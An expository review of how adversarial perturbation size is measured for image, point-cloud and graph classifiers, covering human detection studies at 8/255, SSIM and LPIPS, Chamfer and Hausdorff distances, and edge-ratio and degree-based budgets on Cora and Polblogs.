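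Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers to see why researchers used these norms. Twenty-seven of the papers, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks by pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

### How many people spot a change of 8/255

Two recent studies seem to conflict on whether people notice perturbations at the customary ℓ∞ budget. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds were altered. They identified over 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and a majority of those at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao,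 Li and colleagues, 2026), ten groups of people labeled images as perturbed or clean. They identified only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The tasks differed in ways that would widen the gap between the rates. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean picture and one altered at 8/255, then a second pair with the change at 1/255. Their 50 test images showed ten birds in five versions each, one clean and four altered, so participants could learn what a bird looked like without the noise. Someone who tended to answer "altered" would also often be right, because 40 of the 50 images were altered. Zhao and colleagues mixed 25 altered images with 25 clean ones.

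Zhao's participants were also reluctant to call an image perturbed. At ε = 16 they flagged 42% of the altered images and only 2% of the clean ones, so with equal numbers of each, about 95% of the images they flagged would be altered. At ε = 8 they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. Random guessing would have produced equal rates, so the participants could see something even at ε = 8. The low detection rate reflects their caution as well as their eyesight. Participants more willing to answer "perturbed" would have caught more altered images but also flagged more clean ones.

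Perturbations with the same ℓ∞ budget can also differ greatly in how visible they are, depending on the pattern of the noise. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16. They told participants that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were, and asked for the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the remaining two. These shares measure relative visibility rather than detection rates, because the instructions forced them to average 50%.

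Picture size probably matters too, but neither study varied it. The results roughly agree where participants could compare versions of the same picture. Sen and colleagues' typical participant noticed a one-step attack on the 299×299 panda at an average change of about 4/255 per value, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants also began to notice changes to 224×224 birds at 4/255. A change of 8/255 is usually visible to an attentive viewer who has seen the original, but someone who sees each picture once may often miss it.

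Redgrave and Czajka conclude that tests should give more weight to small budgets, because a human operator could often catch an attack at 8/255. Their argument applies when a person looks at the inputs and the attacker needs to stay hidden. It matters less for Goodfellow's purpose of extending labels to nearby images.

Some uses of adversarial changes require them to be hard to see. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) alter people's photographs so that an image generator trained on them cannot produce convincing fakes. The owner of a photograph presumably wants it to look untouched. Xu and colleagues bound the change in ℓ∞, with examples at 4/255, but warn that earlier protection methods based on fixed patterns can leave visible traces.

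### When a change within the budget alters the label

The customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is based on the assumption that no perturbation within it changes an image's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found many attacked images for which this seems to be false. Their network correctly classified a then-record 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, then the clean versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions.

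To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Their estimate averages 90.46%, which means the three raters correctly labeled roughly 64% of the other 2,629 images.

They also asked GPT-4 to label the attacked images, and used all four sets of answers to decide which images were still valid. An image counted as valid if at least two raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Under this fairly generous rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had produced a picture of something else. The others no longer showed any object clearly.

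Removing the 727 invalid images, whose original labels no longer fit, raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. These images account for about 28% of the network's 2,629 errors.

The estimate of 90.46% is rough. The three raters belonged to the research team, and they made mistakes on clean images too, so the attack did not cause all their errors. On the other hand, people would probably mislabel some of the 7,371 images that the calculation assumes they would all get right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one aimed at people might find misleading pictures within the budget for many more of the 10,000 images. If one accepts the raters' judgements, 727 is therefore better read as a minimum.

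The number also depends on which network the attack targets. Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that images made to attack a robust network fool people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one. Most faint textures have little effect on a robust network, so an attack has to alter features that people also use. As networks become more robust, successful attacks may therefore produce more images whose original label no longer fits.

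In a separate calculation, the team trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, fitted curves to the results, and extended the curves to unlimited computing power and perfect data. The curves levelled off at a robust accuracy near 90%, about the same as the human estimate. The agreement is suggestive, but the curves extend far beyond the best measured result of about 74%. The team estimated that reaching human accuracy would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

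If a perturbation turns a picture of a horse into a picture of something else, a network that still labels it "horse" is wrong, but a robustness test counts the label as correct. Researchers call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples because the model's output stays the same when it should change. In graph models, this fault is known as over-robustness. Adversarial training can encourage it by giving every attacked image its original label. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used during training also create invalid images. They recommend having people identify such images and leaving them out of the benchmark.

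### Structural and learned distances

An obvious response is to replace the norm with a measure designed to match human vision. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two images x and y:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ is the standard deviation, which measures contrast, and σ_xy is the covariance, which shows whether light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants C prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over its windows.

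SSIM can differ between changes that are equal in all four pixel norms. Raising every value in a plain mid-grey area by 8/255 changes only the brightness factor, and SSIM is about 0.998. If a random half of the values are raised by 8/255 and the rest are lowered by the same amount, the contrast factor and SSIM both drop to about 0.48 with the usual constants. The random change adds grain to the smooth surface, while the even one is almost impossible to see without the original beside it.

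However, high SSIM is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly moved copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored 0.77 against a copy of itself with random noise. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the result scored 0.95 against the original portrait, while a noisy copy scored 0.87. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, just-noticeable changes had widely varying SSIM scores, and the simple ℓ3 norm fitted participants' judgements better than SSIM did.

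Learned distances compare images by the values they produce inside a neural network. The best-known one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects. At several layers, it subtracts one image's internal values from the other's and squares the differences. It then sums the squares, using weights fitted to human judgements of which of two distorted pictures is closer to an original.

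Sen and colleagues tested a simpler learned distance without those fitted weights, the difference between two images' 2,048 values in the last hidden layer of the image classifier Inception V3. For the macaw, the median distance at which people just noticed a change was 1.8 for changes to scattered red values and 13.6, more than seven times as large, for an iterative attack. The gap is to be expected, since the attack was designed to disrupt the same network.

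A learned distance is open to the kind of attack it is supposed to measure. LPIPS has fitted weights, but it still relies on the internal values of a network, which small changes to an image can disturb. R-LPIPS, a variant intended to resist such manipulation, uses features from adversarially trained networks. That should make the distance more stable, but adversarial training needs a perturbation budget, so the distance still depends on a choice of budget, usually one set in a pixel norm.

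Combining several measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A test that requires every measure to be small excludes a slightly rotated picture if the rotation is large by any one of them. A test that requires only one measure to be small admits a swapped face that is close to the original under SSIM. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers also check their altered images with human participants until a better measure exists.

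## Measuring change in point sets

Pixel norms do not carry over to point sets, partly because the points have no fixed order. An attacker can also add or remove points, so the clean and altered sets may contain different numbers of points. And because the points are only a sample from a surface, two scans of the same chair may have no points in common.

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) presented some of the first attacks on models that work on points directly. Some of these attacks shifted an object's existing points and others added new ones, so the two kinds need different measures.

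### Four measures of change

Let S be the clean set of n points and S′ the altered set. If the attacker only shifts points, each altered point s′ᵢ still has a known original sᵢ, and the matched ℓ2 distance is

$$D_2(S,S') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|s'_i - s_i\|_2^2}$$

This is the ℓ2 norm used for images, applied to coordinates. It is undefined once the two sets have different numbers of points. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances need no such matching, because they look for the nearest clean point to each altered point:

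$$C(S',S)=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s'\in S'}\min_{s\in S}\|s'-s\|_2,\qquad H(S',S)=\max_{s'\in S'}\min_{s\in S}\|s'-s\|_2$$

The Chamfer distance is the average distance from a point in one set to the nearest point in the other, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances. Neither depends on the order of the points.

A budget can also limit how many points the attacker adds, drops or moves, just as an ℓ0 budget limits how many pixel values change. Xiang's attack adds points by placing copies of existing points exactly on top of the originals, then moving the copies away. A copy that stays where it started adds nothing to the shape, so the team counted only copies that ended up more than 0.01 from the object, which they had scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1.

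### 1,024 points on a sphere

Suppose 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so that neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart. The table compares four changes, using unsquared distances from the altered points to the clean ones.

| Change | Matched ℓ2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every point outward by 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,024 |
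| Move one point outward by 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slide every point 0.05 along the surface | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,024 |
| Delete the upper half of the points | undefined | 0 | 0 | 512 |

Chamfer and Hausdorff rank the first two changes in opposite order. Swelling the whole sphere is about 20 times as large a change as pulling out one spike when measured by Chamfer, but only one-fiftieth as large when measured by Hausdorff. A Chamfer budget of 0.005 would allow the spike but not the swelling, and a Hausdorff budget of 0.05 would do the reverse. Hausdorff probably comes closer here to what a viewer would notice, because the swollen sphere is 1% larger and otherwise identical, while the spike sticks out by half the sphere's radius.

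By either distance, sliding the points is five times as large a change as swelling the sphere, even though the points still lie on the same sphere. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) avoids this by rebuilding the clean surface as a triangle mesh and measuring how far each altered point lies from it. By that measure, the slide has size zero. Rotating a whole object also moves its points, so all these distances require the two sets to be aligned first.

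The last row shows a more serious problem. Both distances are zero even though half the sphere is missing, because every remaining point belongs to the clean set. Measuring from the clean points to the altered ones would detect the loss, since the point at the top of the sphere is about 1.41 from the nearest remaining point.

### One name, several formulas

Papers that report a "Chamfer distance" may have computed different quantities. Xiang and colleagues square each nearest distance and measure only from altered points to clean ones. That direction is enough for their attacks that add points, because these leave the original points in place. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) also squares the distances, but its Chamfer distance adds the averages for both directions, while its Hausdorff distance uses only one. *Minimal Adversarial Examples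 for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) leaves the distances unsquared and uses whichever direction gives the larger result.

Squaring the distances can reverse the ranking of two perturbations. On the sphere, the squared Chamfer distance is 0.0001 for the swelling and about 0.00024 for the spike, so the spike becomes the larger change.

The published numbers are easy to misread for the same reason. Kim's attack had an average Hausdorff distance of 0.0188, and one version of the attack in *Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had 0.0141. Both teams attacked PointNet, a widely used classifier of point sets, with 1,024 points per object from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects. However, Zhang's formula squares the distance and Kim's does not. If both tables follow the printed formulas, 0.0141 corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.12, about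 six times Kim's. The teams also scaled their objects differently, one to a unit cube and the other to a unit ball, which matters because doubling an object's size doubles an unsquared distance and quadruples a squared one.

### A few outlying points

Xiang's experiments show how the choice of distance affects the attack. Xiang's team took 25 objects from each of ten categories and tried to make PointNet misclassify each one as each of the other nine. Shifting points succeeded in all 2,250 cases, with an average matched ℓ2 distance of 0.30. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005 and most of the others moved less than 0.03, whereas an even spread would have moved each point about 0.01.

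Adding points also succeeded every time. When the attack had to keep the Hausdorff distance small, it added 88 points on average, and the farthest lay 0.18 from the object. When it had to keep the Chamfer distance small, it added only 51, but the farthest lay 0.42 away. The Chamfer distance is an average, so it can stay small when a few points are far away, as long as the rest are close.

PointNet computes a list of features for each point, then keeps only the highest value of each feature across the set. This makes it especially sensitive to single points, because one well-placed point can supply that value. Kim and colleagues looked for the fewest points an attack needs to move, and fooled PointNet on 89% of objects by moving 36 of the 1,024 points on average. About half of the points they chose had supplied PointNet's highest values.

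For comparison, Kim's team ran an attack that chose its points at random. It moved 413 points and succeeded on 56% of objects. Its Chamfer distance was nearly five times that of Kim's attack (0.00075 against 0.00016), but its Hausdorff distance was less than a seventh of that attack's (0.0025 against 0.0188), so which attack made the subtler change depends on the measure.

These success rates date from 2018 to 2020 and are a poor guide to how the attacks perform against a network with even a simple defence. Wen and colleagues tested a defence that removes outliers, the points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Removing 1% of the points, about ten per object, cut the success rate of Xiang's shifting attack from 100% to 1.4%.

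### Curvature and combined measures

Wen and colleagues argue that a change that measures as small is easier to see in a point set than in a photograph. In a photograph, texture and shading mask faint noise. A point set has neither, so viewers judge the shape mainly from depth and outline, and a stray point makes the outline look spiky. The team cites perception research in which outlines mattered most for recognising a surface, which makes the argument plausible, but that research did not test altered point sets.

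Their attack, GeoA3, therefore also limits changes in local curvature. For a point p, let N(p) be its k nearest neighbours and n_p the unit vector perpendicular to the surface. The curvature estimate is

$$\kappa(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2},\; n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

On a flat surface, the directions from a point to its neighbours are at right angles to n_p, so κ is zero. On the sphere above, with k = 16, κ is a little under 0.1 at an ordinary point and about 0.95 at the tip of the spike. GeoA3 pairs each altered point with the nearest clean point, squares the difference between their κ values and averages the squares. Swelling the sphere doesn't change the directions between neighbouring points, so its size under this measure is zero.

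GeoA3 minimises the sum of the Chamfer distance, 0.1 times the Hausdorff distance and the curvature measure, while pushing the classifier towards the wrong answer. After the defence removed 1% of the points, 83% of its attacks still worked. That fell to 54% without the curvature term and 25% without the Hausdorff term, but only to 82% without the Chamfer term. The Chamfer distance thus did little to suppress the outliers that this defence catches.

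Zhang and colleagues tested how well the measures agree by running an attack that minimised one measure at a time. Every version of the attack fooled PointNet on all 1,000 test objects, so the rows below differ only in the changes the attack made. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are squared.

| Measure minimised | Matched ℓ2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched ℓ2 | 0.071 | 0.000061 | 0.0141 | 0.0012 |
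| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.000037 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 0.000158 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| Curvature | 0.726 | 0.000347 | 0.0507 | 0.0020 |

Minimising curvature change made the Hausdorff distance almost 20 times as large as minimising that distance directly, and minimising the Hausdorff distance gave the largest curvature change. Some of this conflict may come from the search, because another version achieved a smaller curvature change than the one meant to minimise it. Minimising all four measures together gave a compromise, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0071 and a curvature change of 0.0011. No combination tested was best on every measure.

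None of these measures separates a change of shape from a new sampling of the same shape. Wen's team tried to separate the two by rebuilding a surface from each altered set and drawing fresh points from it. Even a version of their attack designed to still work after this resampling fooled PointNet only 20% of the time. They then 3D-printed 15 of the surfaces that had still fooled it and scanned the prints, and 11 of the scans fooled it too. Much of what a point attack changes is evidently the arrangement of the points, which a second scan would replace.

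### Current practice

Recent papers mostly report several distances. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) uses six, including the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) and *Topo-ADV* (2026) both report Chamfer, Hausdorff and ℓ2 distances. The attack in *Topo-ADV* targets a shape's topology, meaning features such as its holes and separate pieces.

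In many of these evaluations, the distance is measured after the attack, whereas an image budget is a limit set beforehand. For the six-measure comparison, the researchers tuned each attack for the highest success rate and then measured how much it had changed the points. *Topo-ADV* fooled two networks every time on noisy real-world data, but the Chamfer distance was about ten times larger for one (0.0396) than for the other (0.0037). To get a robust accuracy comparable with those for images, a tester would have to set one distance limit before the attack.

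Some attacks do have a fixed limit. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) caps the ℓ∞ size of the change, which it describes as the most widely used measure in the field. It also penalizes the Chamfer distance, because the cap alone does not guarantee that people won't notice the change. The Chamfer distance restricts outliers less than the cap does. A cap of 0.05 on each coordinate rules out the spike on the sphere, but the spike hardly affects the Chamfer distance, which is an average over points.

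### Do the distances track what people see?

There is little direct evidence that they do. In the largest user study, Wen's team showed 128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pictures of a clean point set and two altered versions, one from GeoA3 and the other from Xiang's attack. Participants chose the version that looked more like the clean one. The pictures appeared in random order, and each person completed at most 30 trials. Participants chose the GeoA3 version in 82% of the 1,500 trials.

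This supports Wen's claim that GeoA3 makes less conspicuous changes than Xiang's attack, but participants could have found both versions obviously altered and still preferred one. The study also cannot show which distance matters, because the two attacks differ in several distances at once. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) concludes from an inspection of examples that people would easily notice GeoA3's changes. Zhang's team also found them visible. Both teams were comparing GeoA3 with their own attacks, so neither was neutral.

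Two other studies asked people about suspicious objects. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) showed 20 people a mix of clean point sets and sets in which an attacker had planted a hidden signal for use in training. The most noticeable signal was a small added ball of points. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) used Mechanical Turk to test a deformed traffic cone, drawn into photographs of roads. Participants generally found it no more suspicious than a normal cone, and less suspicious than some ordinary broken ones. They judged the cone in a street scene, where damage is common, so the result does not show how small a change to its points must be to go unnoticed.

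Research on compression comes closer to testing the distances themselves. *A generalized Hausdorff distance based quality metric for point cloud geometry* (Javaheri, Brites and colleagues, 2020) compared distances with the quality scores people gave to compressed point sets. The ordinary Hausdorff distance correlated poorly with the scores. A generalised version, which uses a lower-ranked distance instead of the largest one, did better than the standard industry measures. *Inferring Point Cloud Quality via Graph Similarity* (2020) reviews earlier studies in which distances between individual points also matched people's ratings poorly.

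Compression usually disturbs a whole object, while an attack may pull only a few points outward. The largest distance could therefore be a poor guide to compression quality but still be useful for detecting spikes. None of these studies measured the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance at which people begin to notice an attack, whereas Sen and colleagues did this with pixel norms for photographs. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still uses the Chamfer distance to measure whether people would perceive a change, although the evidence for that use is weak.

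### When the correct class changes

Whether deleting points changes the correct class depends on where they lie. If 1,024 points cover a mug evenly and the handle makes up 5% of its surface, about 51 points lie on the handle. Deleting 51 points at random leaves a recognisable mug, but deleting the handle's points leaves something closer to a bowl or a vase. Kim's budget of 36 points could erase any part with 3.5% of the surface. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) includes a comparison with an older attack that drops the 400 points most important to the classifier, which would be 39% of a 1,024-point set.

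When a classifier mislabels an object after points are deleted, the object may still belong to its original class. Liu and colleagues removed nearly half the points from clean objects, and PointNet misclassified more than 20% of the objects. People might still have recognised many of these from the remaining points. Asking people to name the altered objects, as Sharif and colleagues did for images, would help to distinguish classifier errors from real changes of class. Wen's participants compared resemblance instead of naming objects.

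Moving points can also remove part of a shape. Suppose an attacker moves every point on the back of a chair down onto the seat. Each altered point now lies on or near the clean chair, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances from altered to clean points are close to zero, as is Liu's distance to the surface, even though the shape is now a stool. The Hausdorff distance from clean to altered points would be roughly the height of the missing back. A test that uses a small distance as evidence that the label is still correct should therefore measure in both directions.

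Conspicuous additions can leave an object's class unchanged. In one of Xiang's attacks, three miniature airplanes hover near a bottle, which is still a bottle. People were meant to see the airplanes but not find them suspicious. Liu's team attached thin sticks to objects or pulled parts of their surfaces outward because these visible changes are harder to clean away. After a defence had removed outliers, the stick attack still fooled PointNet on 87% of objects, compared with 49% for an attack that kept the Chamfer distance small.

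But a stick in the right place could also be a handle or a chair leg. How much an object can change before its class changes depends on which other class it could become. Removing just the back turns a chair into a stool, while turning an airplane into a toilet means rebuilding nearly the whole shape. A single Chamfer or Hausdorff budget for all objects may therefore be too large for the chair and smaller than necessary for the airplane.

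## Measuring change in graphs: ratios of edges and nodes

A graph has no natural order any more than a point set does, but an attacker who edits a given graph usually leaves the node numbers alone. A tester therefore knows which node is which and can subtract one adjacency matrix from the other entry by entry, as with images. For an undirected graph with clean matrix A and altered matrix A′, the number of changed edges is

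$$\Delta(A,A') = \sum_{u<v}|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A'-A\|_0$$

The factor of one half is needed because an undirected edge appears twice in the matrix, once in the row of each of its nodes. Omitting it doubles the reported number of changes. The other norms add no information because every entry is 0 or 1. The ℓ1 size therefore equals the ℓ0 size, the ℓ2 size is the square root of the ℓ0 size, and the ℓ∞ size is 1 for any change.

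The edge ratio divides this count by the number of edges in the clean graph. With E for the clean set of edges and E′ for the altered one, it is

$$r = \frac{|E' \setminus E| + |E \setminus E'|}{|E|}$$

where the first term counts added edges and the second counts deleted ones. The ratio can exceed 100%, because an attacker can add more edges than the graph had to begin with.

Changes to a graph can also be measured by something other than an edge count. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, complained that each paper had its own mathematical formulation, which made methods hard to compare. Their general formulation requires only that some distance between the original and perturbed graphs stay below ε, and they noted that few of the candidate distances had been studied closely as measures of an attack. Even among papers that count edges, the same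 budget can allow very different attacks.

### What 5% of the edges amounts to

Researchers use several versions of Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) lists 2,708 papers and 5,429 directed links. Ignoring direction and counting each linked pair once leaves 5,278 edges. A 5% budget allows 263 changes on this undirected version, 271 on the directed version and 399 on the Cora-ML graph that Nettack's developers used.

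About 3.67 million pairs of papers could have an edge between them, and 263 changes affect only 0.007% of those pairs. But each change involves two papers, so the attacker can reach up to 526 papers, 19% of the graph. The attacker could instead use all 263 changes to delete edges and completely detach about 67 papers with the average 3.9 edges each, or 263 papers with only one edge each.

The table compares Cora with Polblogs, a denser network of political blogs, and with a small made-up molecule of 20 atoms and 20 bonds. The size of Polblogs comes from Zügner and colleagues.

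| | Cora | Polblogs | Molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 1,222 | 20 |
| Edges | 5,278 | 16,714 | 20 |
| Average links per node | 3.9 | 27.4 | 2 |
| Changes allowed at 5% | 263 | 835 | 1 |
| Share of all node pairs | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Most nodes the changes can touch | 526 | 1,222 | 2 |
| Nodes of average degree they can detach | 67 | 30 | 0 |

On Polblogs, the attacker can touch every blog but detach fewer than half as many average nodes as on Cora. Relative to the size of the graph, however, the damage from detaching nodes is the same. In a graph with N nodes, the average node has 2|E|/N links, so a budget of r|E| deletions can detach

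$$\frac{r\,|E|}{2\,|E|/N} = \frac{rN}{2}$$

such nodes. At 5% that is 2.5% of the nodes, however dense the graph is. This is a point in favour of the edge ratio over a plain count. But the ratio does not hold constant how many changes there are per node, which is about one for every ten papers on Cora and two for every three blogs on Polblogs.

Percentage budgets are hardly usable for molecules, which have few bonds. Lu and colleagues tested their method on MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules with an average of 17.9 atoms. They list an average of 39.6 edges, which apparently counts each bond in both directions, so an average molecule has about 20 bonds and each bond is about 5% of the total. A 5% budget allows no change to a molecule with 19 bonds and only one change to a molecule with 20 to 39 bonds. Whole numbers are clearer for such small graphs, and Lu and colleagues used total budgets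 of one, two and five changes. If each bond counts once, five changes equal about a quarter of the bonds in an average MUTAG molecule.

### Fragile edges, global budgets and local budgets

A count limits how many edges change but not which ones. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) therefore specifies a set F of fragile edges, the pairs of nodes whose link the attacker can add or remove. All other edges in the clean graph are fixed. If F contains only the existing edges, the attacker can only delete. If F contains every pair that includes a particular node, such as a user account, it represents an attacker who controls that node. With m fragile edges there are 2ᵐ possible graphs, so 20 fragile edges give more than a million.

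Two budgets then restrict the choice. The global budget B limits the number of changes in the whole graph, and the local budget b_v limits the changes to the edges of one node v. Writing E△E′ for the edges that are in one set but not the other, and E_v for the edges of node v, the perturbation set contains every graph that differs from the clean one only in fragile edges and satisfies

$$|E \triangle E'| \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad |E_v \triangle E'_v| \le b_v \ \text{ for every node } v$$

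Neither budget can replace the other. With only a global budget of 263, an attacker on Cora could make all 263 changes to the links of one paper that has four. With only a local budget of one change per paper, the attacker could pair up the papers and change the link between each pair, making 1,354 changes, or 26% of the number of edges.

The meaning of a local budget also depends on edge direction. In a directed graph, Bojchevski and Günnemann count each change against the node where the edge starts, whereas Lu and colleagues count it against the node where the edge ends. If a hundred fake accounts each start following one person, the first rule counts one change against each fake account, and the second counts a hundred against the person. A limit of one change per node would allow this attack under the first rule and forbid it under the second. In an undirected graph, each change counts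 against the nodes at both ends.

Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that the choice of budget also determines what a tester can prove. With only local budgets, they could quickly compute the exact worst case for the family of models they studied, so for every node they found either a certificate or a successful attack. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, because the attacker must divide a shared total among all the nodes. They then computed a bound on the worst case instead, so a node without a certificate may still be robust. Even so, in tests where the attacker could only delete edges, adding a global budget considerably increased the number of certified nodes. An attacker with only local budgets can edit around many nodes at once, and those edits can add up at a node several links away.

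### Nettack's degree-plus-two rule

Nettack sets the attacker's budget at the target node's degree (its number of edges) plus two. Zügner and colleagues tied the budget to degree because they had observed that nodes with many edges are harder to attack. Their formula limits total changes across the whole graph, but when the attacker edits the target directly, every changed edge must touch the target, so the total acts as a local budget.

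The rule allows more changes relative to the number of links when a node has few links. A paper with one link gets three changes, while a paper with 100 links gets 102. As a result, the attack is about equally effective across degrees. After the attack, the model still correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with at least 100.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also tie the budget to the degree d_v, but in a much stricter way:

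$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\ 0)$$

Here s is the strength of the attack. At s = 10, the attacker can make up to three changes to the links of a paper that has four, so it cannot remove them all. At s = 6, the attacker cannot change the links of a paper that has five or fewer, although edits elsewhere can still affect that paper's prediction. Nettack's rule would correspond to s = 13. Two studies can therefore both report a "degree-relative" budget when one allows three changes to a node with a single link and the other allows none.

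Zügner and colleagues limited the number of changes and also required the altered graph to pass a statistical test on its node degrees.

### Node budgets: controlled nodes and injected nodes

Some budgets count nodes instead of edges. The attacker controls a set number or share of the existing nodes and can change only edges that touch them. In the indirect version of Nettack, the attacker controls five neighbours of the target, or 0.18% of the nodes in Cora-ML, and the degree-plus-two rule still limits the number of changes.

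Without such a limit on edges, a node ratio is a poor measure of how much an attacker can change a graph. One per cent of Cora is 27 papers. If each has a single edge, together they have at most 27, or 0.5% of the total. If each has the average number, they have about 105, or 2%. If the attacker picks well-connected papers with 30 edges each, they have up to 810, or 15%. These figures count only the edges that the attacker could delete. An attacker who can also add edges can change any of the 72,738 pairs of papers that include at least one of the 27, which is nearly 14 times the number of edges in the graph.

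In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and links them to existing ones. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker with several fake nodes as the usual case in node classification. Jin and colleagues noted that fake accounts are easy to create. Because the altered graph has more nodes than the clean one, a tester has to add the same number of unlinked nodes to the clean matrix before subtracting one matrix from the other. In the previous section's terms, an edge is fragile if at least one of its ends is a new node. The attacker cannot delete any original edges.

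An injection budget needs at least two numbers, one for how many nodes the attacker may add and one for how many edges each of them may have. Adding 27 nodes to Cora with at most four edges each brings in up to 108 edges, or 2% of the original number. With a cap of 100 edges per node, the same 27 nodes bring in up to 2,700 edges, or 51%. A tester must also say whether the attacker can choose the new nodes' features. A fake paper counts as one node whether its abstract is copied or written to mislead the model, but the misleading abstract makes a stronger attack.

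### Adding feature changes to edge changes

An attacker may also change a node's features, such as the words in a paper's abstract. Zügner and colleagues put both kinds of change into one sum:

$$\sum_u\sum_i |X'_{ui}-X_{ui}| \;+\; \sum_{u<v}|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}| \;\le\; \Delta$$

Adding or removing one word therefore counts as much toward the budget as adding or removing one edge. This lets the attack compare all possible edits and make whichever one does the most damage, but words and edges are not inherently equivalent. In Cora, changing one word alters one of 1,433 entries in a paper's description, whereas adding an edge brings in a neighbour's entire description. When Zügner and colleagues limited the attack to one kind of change, changing edges had a stronger effect than changing words on the model that guided the attack.

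The sum makes even less sense when features are continuous. If nodes are people and one feature is age, a change of one unit could be one year or the full range of ages, depending on how the researcher scaled the data. A weight on the first sum would set how much a feature change counts relative to an edge change, but researchers would have to justify the weight. Reporting separate budgets for features and edges avoids the problem, but leaves two numbers to compare instead of one.

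### Additions and deletions are not symmetric

The edge ratio counts added and deleted edges equally, but in a sparse graph far more edges can be added than deleted. Cora has 5,278 edges to delete and 3.66 million missing edges to add, or 693 possible additions for every possible deletion. The corresponding figure is 44 for Polblogs and 8.5 for the 20-atom molecule. An attacker who deletes exactly 263 edges from Cora can produce about 10⁴⁵² different graphs. If the 263 changes can be additions or deletions, the number is about 10¹²⁰².

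Adding edges can also bring in new evidence for a wrong label, which deleting edges cannot do. Suppose a model labels each paper by a majority vote of its neighbours, and a paper has four neighbours, all on the same topic. Adding edges to five papers on another topic changes its label to that topic. Deleting edges can only remove votes for the original topic, so no other topic can win. A real GNN also uses the paper's own words, so losing neighbours can still change its prediction.

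Bojchevski and Günnemann's results agree with this. Under the same local budgets, they certified significantly more nodes when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. They also found that nodes were more robust if most of the nodes within two links belonged to the same class, as one would expect if deletions mainly remove some of many agreeing neighbours.

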